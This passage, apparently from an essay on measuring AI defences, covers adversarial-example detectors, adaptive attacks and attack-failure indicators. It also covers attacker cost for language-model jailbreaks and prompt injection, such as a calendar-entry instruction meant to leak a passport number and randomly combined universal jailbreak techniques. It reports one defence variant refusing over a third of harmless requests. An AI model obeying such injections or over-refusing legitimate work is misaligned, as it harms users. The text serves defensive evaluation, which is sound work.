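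Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the separate detectors to survive because they looked strong. An ordinary classifier picks a class, then only that class's detector decides whether to accept the image. The inventors' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, so it might use up its budget on a detector that the system never consulted. The new attack chose one wrong class, made the classifier output it, and then tried to raise that class's detector score. It repeated this for every other wrong class and kept the best result.

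Tramèr and colleagues think that 11% and 37% are close to the true values, and their reasons are a good model for anyone reporting a partial defence. The defence is simple and shows no sign of obfuscated gradients. Its detectors respond to features that people can recognise, as other robust models do. The attacks are also simple, which leaves less room for mistakes. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered accuracy by only one more point. This last reason is the easiest to check, but it covers only the changes to the attack that the testers thought to try.

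### Language models

Nasr and colleagues found that language-model defences were being tested to a lower standard than image-classifier defences had been a decade earlier. Many developers used a fixed list of known attacks, or ran a general attack program without adapting it to their defence.

Adapting the attacks made them much more successful. Against two defences that add instructions to the model's prompt, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Another method, which trains models to resist jailbreaks, failed on every request in the benchmark. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The last two of the 12 defences relied on a secret, and the attacks got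 past both.

PIGuard stopped 29% of attacks made by an automated search. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat some of the defences. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because hundreds of people had many attempts between them. Still, they show that a person may succeed at a task where the search fails, so PIGuard's 29% is only an upper limit.

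Shi and colleagues tested eight defences for Google's Gemini 2.0 model with three automated attacks. The attacks used an instruction hidden in a calendar entry to try to make the assistant reveal the user's passport number. The researchers developed one version of each attack against the undefended model and another against the model with the defence in place, then tried both on the defended model.

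The adaptive attack did at least as well as the non-adaptive one in 16 of the 24 combinations. It did worse in the other eight, even though an adaptive attacker could have used the non-adaptive attack instead. Shi and colleagues suspect that, much as with obfuscated gradients, the defence made the feedback to the search less informative without making the model much safer. An adaptive attack also did worse than a non-adaptive one in the 2026 tests of Progent.

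Running a large number of attacks does not rule out that the attack was weak. The output filter also tested in 2026 let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks, one of the best records of any language-model defence. If those attacks had been independent, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the true success rate was below about 3 / 15,000, or 0.02%. But that limit would apply only to further attacks of the same kind from the same attacker, and running more of them would make the figure more precise without testing the filter against a more skilled attacker.

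### Comparing stronger and weaker attackers

Many warning signs follow from one principle. An attacker with more knowledge, access or freedom can do everything that a more limited attacker can do, and should therefore succeed at least as often. Athalye and colleagues list several such comparisons, and Tramèr and colleagues stress the first one below:

| Should do at least as well | Than this |
|---|---|
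| An attacker who knows the defence | One who does not |
| An attacker who sees the model's internals | One who can only send queries |
| A search in many small steps | A single large step |
| A search that follows the gradient | Random changes |
| A larger perturbation budget | A smaller one |

If a weaker attack beats a stronger one, the stronger one has a fault, and even similar results can be suspicious. In the original evaluation of the mixing defence, the adaptive attack did little better than an unaware one on an adversarially trained classifier. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a warning and looked at the code. The attack ran several separate searches and averaged the altered images, most of which had failed. When they averaged the gradient at each step instead, accuracy under attack fell from about 57% to 43.9%.

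Testers should also try an attack with an unlimited budget, which ought to succeed every time. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each may change by 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier has to give all these images the same answer, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy cannot exceed 10%. One of the 13 defences appeared to keep nearly 40% accuracy at this budget. Its inventors took this as evidence of real robustness because accuracy had fallen as the budget grew. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the attack was not working properly, and a better one brought accuracy below 5% at a budget of 0.031.

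A detector could reject a grey image, but an attacker with an unlimited budget can instead replace the photograph with a genuine one of something else that the detector accepts, so every attack should still succeed. Text attacks on language models usually have no comparable budget, so this check does not carry over to filters, although testers can check whether the success rate is still rising when they stop sending queries.

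### Looking inside a failed attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), turned these warning signs into automatic measurements. A program records the search as it runs and checks for six problems:

| Indicator | What it detects | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | Approximate the faulty step |
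| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by 10% or more | Average over random draws |
| Silent success | The search found an adversarial example but returned a later image that was not one | Correct the program |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still falling by 1% or more over the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in for the system but not the full system | Include the whole defence in the objective |
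| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the budget | Change the objective |

The third problem is a programming mistake that Pintor and colleagues found in the four most widely used software libraries' implementations of one of the most common attacks. Because of it, many published evaluations may have counted successful attacks as failures.

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 images for each. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator, and correcting the problems lowered robust accuracy to between 0% and 9%. The defence left with 9% still triggered two indicators, so they warned that a better attack might lower its accuracy further. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of the same type of defence to almost 0%.

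One of the seven was Deep Neural Rejection, a relative of the Neural Rejection detector that Melacci and colleagues used for comparison. It had kept 75% accuracy under the original attack, but that attack stopped too early and sometimes got stuck on images that the detector rejected. A longer search that avoided the rejection category reduced its accuracy to 3%. Sotgiu led the work on Deep Neural Rejection and co-wrote both this study and the one on the rule-based detector, so his later caution about such detectors rests partly on this experience.

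A sound defence can also trigger an indicator. Pintor and colleagues examined six well-regarded classifiers with standard attacks, and for each one the unlimited attack failed on some of the ten images they tried. They call these evaluations unreliable, which is fair as a comment on the attacks but does not show how wrong the accuracy figures are. Several of the classifiers used forms of adversarial training, which, according to Zimmermann and colleagues, is the only general-purpose defence to have withstood years of attempts to break it. Pintor and colleagues also stress that an attack that triggers no indicators may still miss adversarial examples that a stronger attack would find.

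### Planting a weakness

The test by Zimmermann and colleagues asks whether an attack can find an adversarial example that is certain to exist. It modifies the defended classifier separately for each image:

1. Take many slightly altered copies of the image. Some lie well inside the perturbation budget, and one or more lie exactly at its edge.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the inner copies in one class and the edge copies in another.
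4. Run the original attack on the modified classifier.

Each edge copy is now an adversarial example that the budget allows. The attack's score is the share of images for which it finds one, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%. They also try the same number of random changes. If those succeed nearly as often, the test is too easy to distinguish a strong attack from a weak one.

For detectors, an attack must pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted example. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, because the detector may reject few images in this artificial task. The inverted version therefore reverses the detector's decision and plants examples that the original detector would reject. An attack that passes both versions must be taking the detector into account.

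Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 defences, two of which had not yet been broken, and 11 of the evaluations failed. In one case, the attack found the planted example for only 4% of images. A setting in the code had allowed the classifier to change during the attack. With that corrected and more steps, the attack found the planted example for 100% of images, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60% to at most 1%.

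The other was a detector with a reported robust accuracy of 99%. Its inventors had used an attack that did not account for the detector, and this attack scored 26% on the regular version of the test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that also made the network's internal representation of the image resemble that of an ordinary image from another class. The new attack scored 99% on the test and reduced the detector's robust accuracy to below 12%.

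Two weak evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the inventors had set it to move away from the classifier's answer instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Four of the stronger attacks failed the test even though they had broken their defences. A failure therefore shows that an attack is probably too weak to measure the defence's remaining robustness, but it doesn't show that any robustness remains.

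### The rule-based detector under the same checks

In several of Melacci and colleagues' results, the attack that uses the rules is weaker than the one that doesn't. On one of their models, accuracy is 49.8% under the rule-aware attack but 43.3% under the attack that doesn't use the rules. An attacker who knows the rules can ignore them, so the model's true accuracy against an informed attacker is at most 43.3%. The rule-aware attack must also have missed an existing adversarial example on at least 6.5% of images. The gap was larger, at nine points, for the lighter version of the full defence on ANIMALS.

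A likely cause is the attack's objective, which includes the term α × φ. The detector accepts an image as soon as the constraint loss φ falls to the threshold τ, so reducing it further gains the attacker nothing. But the objective continues to reward lower values, and the search may give up progress towards a wrong label to get them. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem with another of their ten detectors by using a penalty that drops to zero once the image looks ordinary enough. The equivalent here would be

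α × max(φ − τ, 0)

Tramèr and colleagues argue more generally that a lower loss should always bring the attack closer to success, because otherwise the search will waste its budget.

The results of APGD-T, which ignores the rules, also show a transfer failure. On about 79% of the ANIMALS images, the attack fooled the rule-trained classifier, but the detector rejected the altered image. The full defence's 97.3% under this attack therefore measures how the detector performs against an attack that was not aimed at it.

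Other comparisons are more reassuring. The Square attack, which uses only the classifier's scores, was weaker than every gradient-based attack on each of the three ANIMALS systems, so this comparison shows no sign of obfuscated gradients. On the fine-tuned full defence, the rule-aware attack was the strongest of the five, as it should be. Its result of 60.7% passes this check, but the same attack fell short on other models, and I expect a better objective to lower the figure.

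### What a robust detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) offers a check that needs no new attack. Tramèr proved that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects an input, ignoring how much computation the classifier needs.

Suppose that a system accepts an image x and labels it correctly. Suppose also that, for every image within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image. The new classifier works as follows:

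1. It receives an image z, which an attacker has made by changing x by at most ε/2.
2. It searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the original system accepts.
3. It outputs the label that the original system gives to that image.

The search always finds an image that the original system accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of z. The image found lies within ε/2 of z, and z lies within ε/2 of x, so the image is at most ε from x. The original system either rejects or correctly labels every image within that distance. Since it accepted this one, the label is correct.

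Nobody could run this classifier, since there are far too many images to search, but it helps to check whether a reported result is plausible. Suppose the inventors of a detector for small colour photographs report 95% accuracy on clean images and 95% robust accuracy when each pixel may change by 16/255. At least 90% of images must then count towards both figures, which implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. Five of the six well-regarded classifiers that Pintor and colleagues tested at that budget scored between 47% and 64%. The sixth scored 90%, but that score is doubtful because the unlimited attack failed on all ten images they tried. It is more likely that the detector's inventors used a weak attack than that they solved a much harder problem than detection.

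Tramèr applied this reasoning to a set of published detectors and found that most of their claims, if true, would imply the existence of classifiers far better than the best then known. This argument can't disprove a claim outright, because a detector might achieve with little computation what a classifier could achieve only with an infeasible amount.

This check suggests that the rule-based detector's result on ANIMALS is believable. The full defence scores 93.2% on clean images and 60.7% under attack, so it succeeds on at least 53.9% of images in both cases. This implies that a classifier exists with 53.9% robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 0.25. Adversarially trained classifiers do better than that at a distance of 0.5, though on a different dataset of much smaller photographs.

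### Certified guarantees as a lower limit

A *certified* defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within the budget, known or unknown, can change specific answers. The proof therefore gives a lower limit on robustness, which testing cannot do.

The most common method for large networks is *randomised smoothing*. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and outputs the most frequent label. A small change to the image can alter these frequencies only by a limited amount. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label appears on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, no change with a Euclidean length below

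σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is about 0.64. If p is only 0.6, it is about 0.13.

MultiGuard, which Jia, Qu and Gong introduced in 2022, extends this method to classifiers that give an image several labels. It counts how often each label appears across the noisy copies and outputs the most frequent ones. In simplified form, an attack of length R can lower a true label's frequency from p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), and raise a false label's from q to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + R/σ). With σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, a true label at 90% cannot fall below about 78% and a false label at 40% cannot rise above about 60%, so the false label cannot overtake the true one.

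MultiGuard uses such comparisons to calculate how many of an image's true labels are certain to remain in its output. For example, it might guarantee that at least two of three true labels remain under any attack of a given size. That is weaker than a guarantee that the main label is right, and it does not rule out false labels appearing beside the true ones.

Certificates have other drawbacks. Smoothing requires many runs of the classifier for each image, the noise usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and the guarantee covers only the kind of change addressed in the proof. Because the system estimates the frequencies from a sample, the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues noted that certified defences had not reached the robustness of adversarial training. For language models, Shi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that formal worst-case guarantees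 existed only for small models in toy settings.

With a certificate, a developer can state an interval. If L is the certified accuracy of a system and U is its accuracy under the strongest attacks tried, the true robust accuracy lies between L and U. The residual benefit then lies between

L(defended) − U(undefended) and U(defended) − L(undefended)

The rule-based detector has no certificate, so both lower limits are zero. On ANIMALS, the benefit could be anything from −12.9 to 60.7 points, a wider range than the earlier 11.4 to 60.7, which covered only the five attacks that Melacci and colleagues ran. If someone proved that the full defence kept at least 30% accuracy at the same budget, the interval would narrow to 17.1 to 60.7 points, and the defence would certainly have some benefit. The proof would have to apply to the defended system itself, because a certificate for a smoothed version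 would describe a different classifier, which would need its own attacks and baseline.

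## Stating the benefit as cost to the attacker

A residual benefit in percentage points, even a proven one, holds for only one attacker budget, such as a limit on queries or on how much an image may be changed. With a larger budget, more attacks succeed both with and without the defence, and the difference between the two success rates changes. A developer can instead report how much larger a budget an attacker needs because of the defence.

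### What one success rate leaves out

The attack success rate here is the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within its budget. Suppose one language model writes a defamatory article when first asked, and another refuses nine times before complying. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test with ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort.

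Their experiments produced a similar case. Within ten attempts, three kinds of attack all succeeded on every request against the base version of the model Tulu 3. But to succeed on half the requests, an attacker using fixed templates needed an average of 9.2 trillion floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per request, while one using a gradient-based search needed 59.3 trillion.

A low success rate at a small budget can mislead in the other direction. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success would grow like this:

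| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% | 4.3 |
| 50 | 50.6% | 94.7% | 44.1 |
| 300 | 98.5% | 100.0% | 1.5 |

Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse some requests every time, and a person who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the table predicts. Even so, the difference between two systems can look small, large or negligible depending on the budget the testers chose.

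### Reading two curves

The remedy is to plot the attacker's success rate against the attacker's budget, with one curve for the defended system and one for the undefended baseline. The budget can be perturbation size, number of queries, hours of expert work or money. Each curve should show the testers' best attack at each budget.

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) give enough data to draw a rough pair of curves. They trained language models to look for signs of manipulation in a conversation before answering. The table shows the success rate, in per cent, of one automated attack given three, five or ten independent attempts at each request.

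| Attempts allowed | Llama 3.1, undefended | Llama 3.1 with TRACE | Qwen3, undefended | Qwen3 with TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5 | 11.7 | 68.3 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 21.7 | 80.8 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 90.8 | 38.3 | 95.8 | 16.7 |

The vertical gap between the undefended and defended models' curves is the defence's residual benefit at a given budget. For Llama, the gap is 55.8 points at three attempts, 60.0 at five and 52.5 at ten. It shrinks between five and ten attempts because the attack has already succeeded on most requests to the undefended model, while its success rate on the defended model is still rising.

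The horizontal gap is the extra budget that the attacker needs for the same success rate. The defended Llama model never reaches 90.8% in the table, so this gap has to be estimated. Between the fifth and tenth attempts, the attack succeeded on about 21% of the requests on which it had failed so far. If every further five attempts succeeded on the same share of the remaining requests, the attack would reach 90.8% after about 50 attempts, five times the ten needed on the undefended model. The extra distortion that Carlini and Wagner measured for the detectors they tested is also a horizontal gap, measured where nearly every attack succeeds.

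If the two curves meet near 100%, the defence only delays the attacker. It can still be useful if real attackers give up or the operator stops them before that point. If the curves meet at a lower success rate, the defence has stopped helping even though both systems still resist some attacks. This happened with rule training on CIFAR-100, which helped only at small budgets.

A curve can also level off below 100%, so that more of the same attack achieves nothing. The defence may have stopped the attack for good, or the attack may be too limited, in which case a better one would make the curve rise again.

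Finally, the curves can cross, and beyond that point the defence makes the system easier to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with a version that had extra safety training. The table gives compute in trillions of operations per request, and every attack had up to ten attempts.

| Attack | Cost to succeed on half the requests: original | With safety training | Success rate: original | With safety training |
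|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search | Never reached | 189.0 | 36% | 67% |
| A second model rewrites the request | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% | 75% |
| Fixed templates | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% | 83% |

Safety training raised the cost of the second attack by 43%, but it made the gradient-based search much more successful. An attacker who wants to succeed on half the requests will choose the attack that achieves this at the lowest cost. For both models, that attack is the set of fixed templates, so the training raised this attacker's cost by 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5.

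### The cost ratio

Miah and colleagues summarise the benefit in one number, which they call the Defense Robustness Index. They first calculate the cost of each successful attack:

cost per success = mean effort per request / attack success rate

The mean includes the effort that the attacker wasted on requests that never succeeded. The cost ratio is then

cost per success with the defence / cost per success without it

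Suppose that an attacker sends an average of 10 queries per request to an undefended model and succeeds on 80% of requests. Each success then takes an average of 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 queries. With the defence, the attacker sends an average of 40 queries per request and succeeds on 20%, so each success takes 40 / 0.2 = 200 queries. The defence therefore multiplies the queries needed per success by 200 / 12.5 = 16. The longer search and the lower success rate each contribute a factor of four.

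For the Llama model in the earlier table, the attacker made an average of 3.5 attempts per request without the defence and 8.0 with it. The number of attempts per success rose from 3.9 to 20.9, a factor of 5.4. This is close to the fivefold increase in the estimate of 50 attempts against ten.

Miah and colleagues report ratios from 3.1 to 121.9 for the same model across seven other attacks, all of which used conversations of several turns. These ratios are not comparable with one another, because effort was counted in conversation turns for some attacks and in whole attempts or rounds of search for others. It also helps to split each ratio into the change in success rate and the change in the attacker's mean effort. The ratio for one of the attacks, Crescendo, was 5.2, almost entirely because the success rate fell by that factor, from 74.2% to 14.2%, while mean effort hardly changed.

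The largest ratio is also the least certain. It comes from the ICON attack, which succeeded on two of 120 requests (1.7%). After only the first of its two training stages, the defence let three requests through and the ratio was 82.9, so one fewer success raised the ratio by almost half. With no successes, the formula divides by zero and the ratio is infinite, however few requests the testers tried.

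The maximum number of attempts can distort the ratio too. If every attempt on every request has the same chance p of success, and the attacker stops after K attempts, then

mean effort = (1 − (1 − p)ᴷ) / p

success rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

The attacker therefore needs an average of 1 / p attempts per success, whatever the maximum. But p usually differs between requests. Suppose that half of the requests succeed at the first attempt and the rest never succeed. With a maximum of ten attempts per request, the attacker makes an average of 5.5 attempts per request and 11 per success. With a maximum of 100, the average is 101 per success, although the defence is the same. A sensible attacker would give up on a request after one failure and need only about two attempts per success.

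A low maximum number of rounds can instead overstate the benefit. An attacker who needs 20 rounds to learn how a filter behaves will have no successes in a test that stops after ten, so the ratio will be infinite. In a test that allows 50, the same attacker might need little more than 20 rounds per success. Some of the attacks that Miah and colleagues ran had at most three attempts per request, so their ratios are weak evidence of how a patient attacker would do.

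The ratio also leaves out the defence's effect on legitimate users. Miah and colleagues tried a simpler version of their training, and one of the attacks succeeded on 0.8% of requests, compared with 90.8% on the undefended model. That version's cost ratio would be above 100, but it refused 36.7% of a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from 6.8%. The full version let the same attack succeed on 20.8% of requests and refused 7.0% of the harmless ones.

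These ratios also come from attacks not designed to evade TRACE. The model checks for 11 kinds of manipulation, and Miah and colleagues accept that an attacker who knew the list could write prompts to avoid them. An adaptive attacker would probably need less effort to beat the defence, so the ratios don't measure the benefit that would remain against one.

### A success rate that penalises effort

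Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, proposed another single number in October 2026. They keep the ordinary success rate but give less credit for a success that took many queries. A failed attack scores zero, and a successful one scores

1 − c × (K / N)²

where K is the number of queries after the first, N is the maximum, and c sets the size of the penalty. They set c to 0.2, so a success at the first query scores 1 and a success at the very end scores 0.8. The cost-aware success rate is the average score over all requests.

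Menon and Cheng penalise queries because each one gives the operator another chance to notice the attack and intervene. The score is therefore meant to reflect the attacker's exposure more than the resources the attack uses, and it does not count computation the attacker does in private. They recommend publishing the score beside the ordinary success rate.

A test of the cost-aware success rate used three attacks on three undefended models, with 100 harmful requests. A gradient-based attack had ordinary success rates of 46% to 54%, and its cost-aware rates were 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points lower. An attack that makes a single query had the same rate on both measures.

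For the third attack, PAIR, the cost-aware score added no information. PAIR's ordinary success rates on the three models were 17%, 31% and 60%, and its cost-aware rates were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%, each exactly 0.8 times the ordinary rate. PAIR had used all 20 of its rounds in the experiments, so every success received the full penalty. Menon and Cheng suggest that the discount was larger than for the gradient-based attack because each round of PAIR costs more, but the formula counts rounds regardless of their cost.

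Because the penalty is so small, the score also understates how much a defence increases an attacker's effort. In the example with a cost ratio of 16, suppose the maximum is 40 additional queries, and successful attacks use 10 of them without the defence and all 40 with it. The cost-aware success rate is then 79% without the defence and 16% with it. These are close to the ordinary rates of 80% and 20%, although each success now takes 16 times as many queries. A larger value of c would show more of the difference, but the formula does not determine the right value.

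### The price of a jailbreak on FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimated the cost in dollars of finding a *universal jailbreak*, a jailbreak that an attacker can reuse on many different requests. To qualify, it had to succeed on at least 75% of the test requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

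The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. To save money, they tested each combination in three stages:

1. They tried it on eight requests in each area and kept it for an area if it succeeded on at least half.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests, again requiring half.
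3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the area and required 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-made combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

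The expert's knowledge made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations qualified, compared with 6.3% of random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The prices of $58 and $278 are for random search and exclude the expert's time, so they do not show what a skilled attacker would pay.

The prices also depend on how one defines them. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, an attacker could break Grok 4.5 in the cyber area for $24. The technical report's estimate for the same case is $206. The $24 figure is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The $206 figure estimates what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably, and it treats near-copies of one idea as partly the same discovery.

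That estimate assumes the attacker runs a cheap test of each combination before paying for a full one. Without the cheap test, the cost for Grok 4.5 in the cyber area rises to $954. Across all the areas where Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks, skipping the cheap test multiplies the cost by about 5 to 11. The models rank in the same order under every method the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar estimates.

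The announcement also overstates one result by describing $58 as enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of an attack that works in at least one area, and no combination met the threshold for biological threats on that model.

Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries something, observes the answer and revises the attempt. They expect such attacks to be more effective against the best-protected models but too expensive to run on this scale. Even the expert had not tuned the 500 combinations to any particular model. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test. The results therefore show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist a large set of prepared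 attacks, which is a much weaker result than resisting an adaptive attacker.

The leaderboard has no undefended baseline either. It compares complete products, each with its own training, filters and monitoring, so nobody can calculate from it how much any one defence adds. The closest it comes to a baseline is a comparison of two versions of Grok. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had a similar or larger number in every other area.

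FAR.AI said it would update the leaderboard with each major release. On 11 November 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave only the July results.

### When no attack succeeds

A search that finds nothing still provides a limit, as with the output filter's 15,000 attacks. If a share p of all possible combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. With p = 0.3%, this chance is about 5%. A tester who sees no successes in 1,000 can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations work. For n trials without a success, the limit is approximately

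3 / n

because −ln(0.05) is close to 3. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the tester would need 3,000 trials.

The same reasoning gives a minimum cost. If fewer than 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker who tries them at random should expect to test at least 333 before finding one. At $10 per test, that is about $3,300. Timm and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation and concluded that if a universal jailbreak exists for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it.

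The $14,200 figure is the same for every model and area in which the researchers found no jailbreaks, whether or not the attacker uses the cheap preliminary test. But where they did find jailbreaks, the test cut costs by a factor of at least 4.6. The true minimum for an attacker who runs the test first may therefore be well below $14,200.

The 0.3% limit also applies only to combinations drawn at random from the same collection. The expert's 500 failures do not give a similar limit for experts in general, because one person chose all the combinations. A different expert, or the same one after a week studying a particular model, might choose combinations that work far more often.

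Scoring errors also matter. FAR.AI's automated judges missed 23.6% of the successful attacks in a sample that people also checked. At that rate, a combination that succeeded on 90% of requests would appear to succeed on about 69%, below the threshold. But the human checkers also reviewed 100 random responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two earlier models, and found no successful attacks. By the same rule, fewer than about 3% of such attacks on each model succeeded, so the judges probably hadn't missed many.

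The rule also gives a lower bound on the cost ratio when there are no successes. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example spends 40 queries on each of 120 requests to the defended model and never succeeds. The success rate is below 3 / 120 = 2.5% with 95% confidence, so each success takes at least 40 / 0.025 = 1,600 queries on average. The undefended model takes 12.5, so the ratio is at least 128. If the testers had tried only 12 requests, also without success, the lower bound would be only about 14. That figure uses the exact limit of 22% because the approximation is poor for so few trials.

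### Hours of expert work

When people rather than programs carry out the attacks, testers often report the effort in hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, Davies said that the time its testers needed to find universal jailbreaks rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models, a 42-fold increase. Testers needed about 5 hours to obtain help with biological misuse, compared with about 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

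The institute still broke every system it tested. The curves for old and new models both reach 100%, but attacks that took minutes on the old models take hours on the new ones. Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

These times depend on who is attacking. Davies notes that attackers become more sophisticated as defences improve, so a team that needs 7 hours today might have needed far longer with last year's methods. The 42-fold increase may therefore understate how much the defences improved. The time could be very different for a beginner, or for someone using another person's finished jailbreak.

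Anthropic has tested its *constitutional classifiers*, filters on the inputs and outputs of its Claude models, on a much larger scale. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues estimated that people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the second version.

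If successes arrived at a constant rate, 3,000 hours without one would mean fewer than about one per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. But the total doesn't show how long each person persisted. Suppose 300 people work for 10 hours each, and any of them would need 20 hours to understand the filter well enough to beat it. The test would record 3,000 hours and no successes, although any one of them could have beaten the filter by working twice as long. Readers therefore need to know how long the most persistent people worked and how skilled they were, as well as the total.

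### Whether a day of rented computing is security

Nasr and colleagues' earlier objection applies to defences that take this much computation to break. They argue that a defence that can be broken with a day of computing is not secure in the way that cryptography is. They accept that many real systems are secure only because breaking them would take too much computation, but by "too much" they mean more than current technology can provide.

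These defences raise an attacker's costs far less than modern ciphers, which commonly use 128-bit keys. Adding one bit to a cryptographic key doubles the work of guessing it, so a cost ratio of 16 is equivalent to four bits. TRACE's highest ratio, 121.9, is equivalent to about seven bits, and the ratio between $58 and $14,200 on FAR.AI's leaderboard is equivalent to about eight.

An attack can still be quick after a defence has multiplied the time it takes by a large ratio. In the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, the gradient-based attack needed the most computation of the three. It took between 3 and 10 hours on a single graphics processor to attack 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. If a defence multiplied this by 16, the attack would still take less than an hour per request.

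Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that attackers have limited budgets and look for a return on what they spend. In their view, a defender does not need perfect robustness and should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers. They offer no evidence about what real attackers are willing to pay, but the argument can be tested on examples. An attack is worth making when

C < N × v

where C is the cost of finding it, N is the number of times the attacker can use it, and v is the value of each use.

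Suppose a fraudster expects to earn $2 from each victim and needs a new attack for each one. If a query costs 5 cents, an attack that takes 12.5 queries costs about 63 cents and makes a profit, while one that takes 200 queries costs $10 and makes a loss. This 16-fold increase in cost is enough to stop the fraud, even though anyone could afford the computing.

If the fraudster can reuse one attack on 10,000 victims, an attack that costs $14,200 to find costs only $1.42 per victim, and the fraud is profitable again. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only one success and value it at far more than $14,200. For these attackers, Nasr and colleagues are right, and a defence that takes a day of computing to break offers little protection by itself.

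Attackers' ability to switch models limits the benefit further. According to FAR.AI's announcement, the overall safety of these models depends on the weakest ones within reach. If Grok 4.5 is good enough for an attacker's purpose, the attacker only has to pay to break Grok 4.5, however much it would cost to break a better-protected model.

Deterrence is therefore most plausible when each success is worth little, the attacker cannot reuse an attack widely, and no cheaper model would serve the purpose. The study of cybercrime forums by Hughes, Collier and Thomas is consistent with this, since safeguards there seemed to hold back beginners but not determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues tested only whether a defence can be broken and left the cost of breaking it to future work. A curve of attack success against budget can show both, as long as it extends to a budget as large as theirs and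 the attacker at every point knows how the defence works.

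## Whether an outsider could work out the hidden rules

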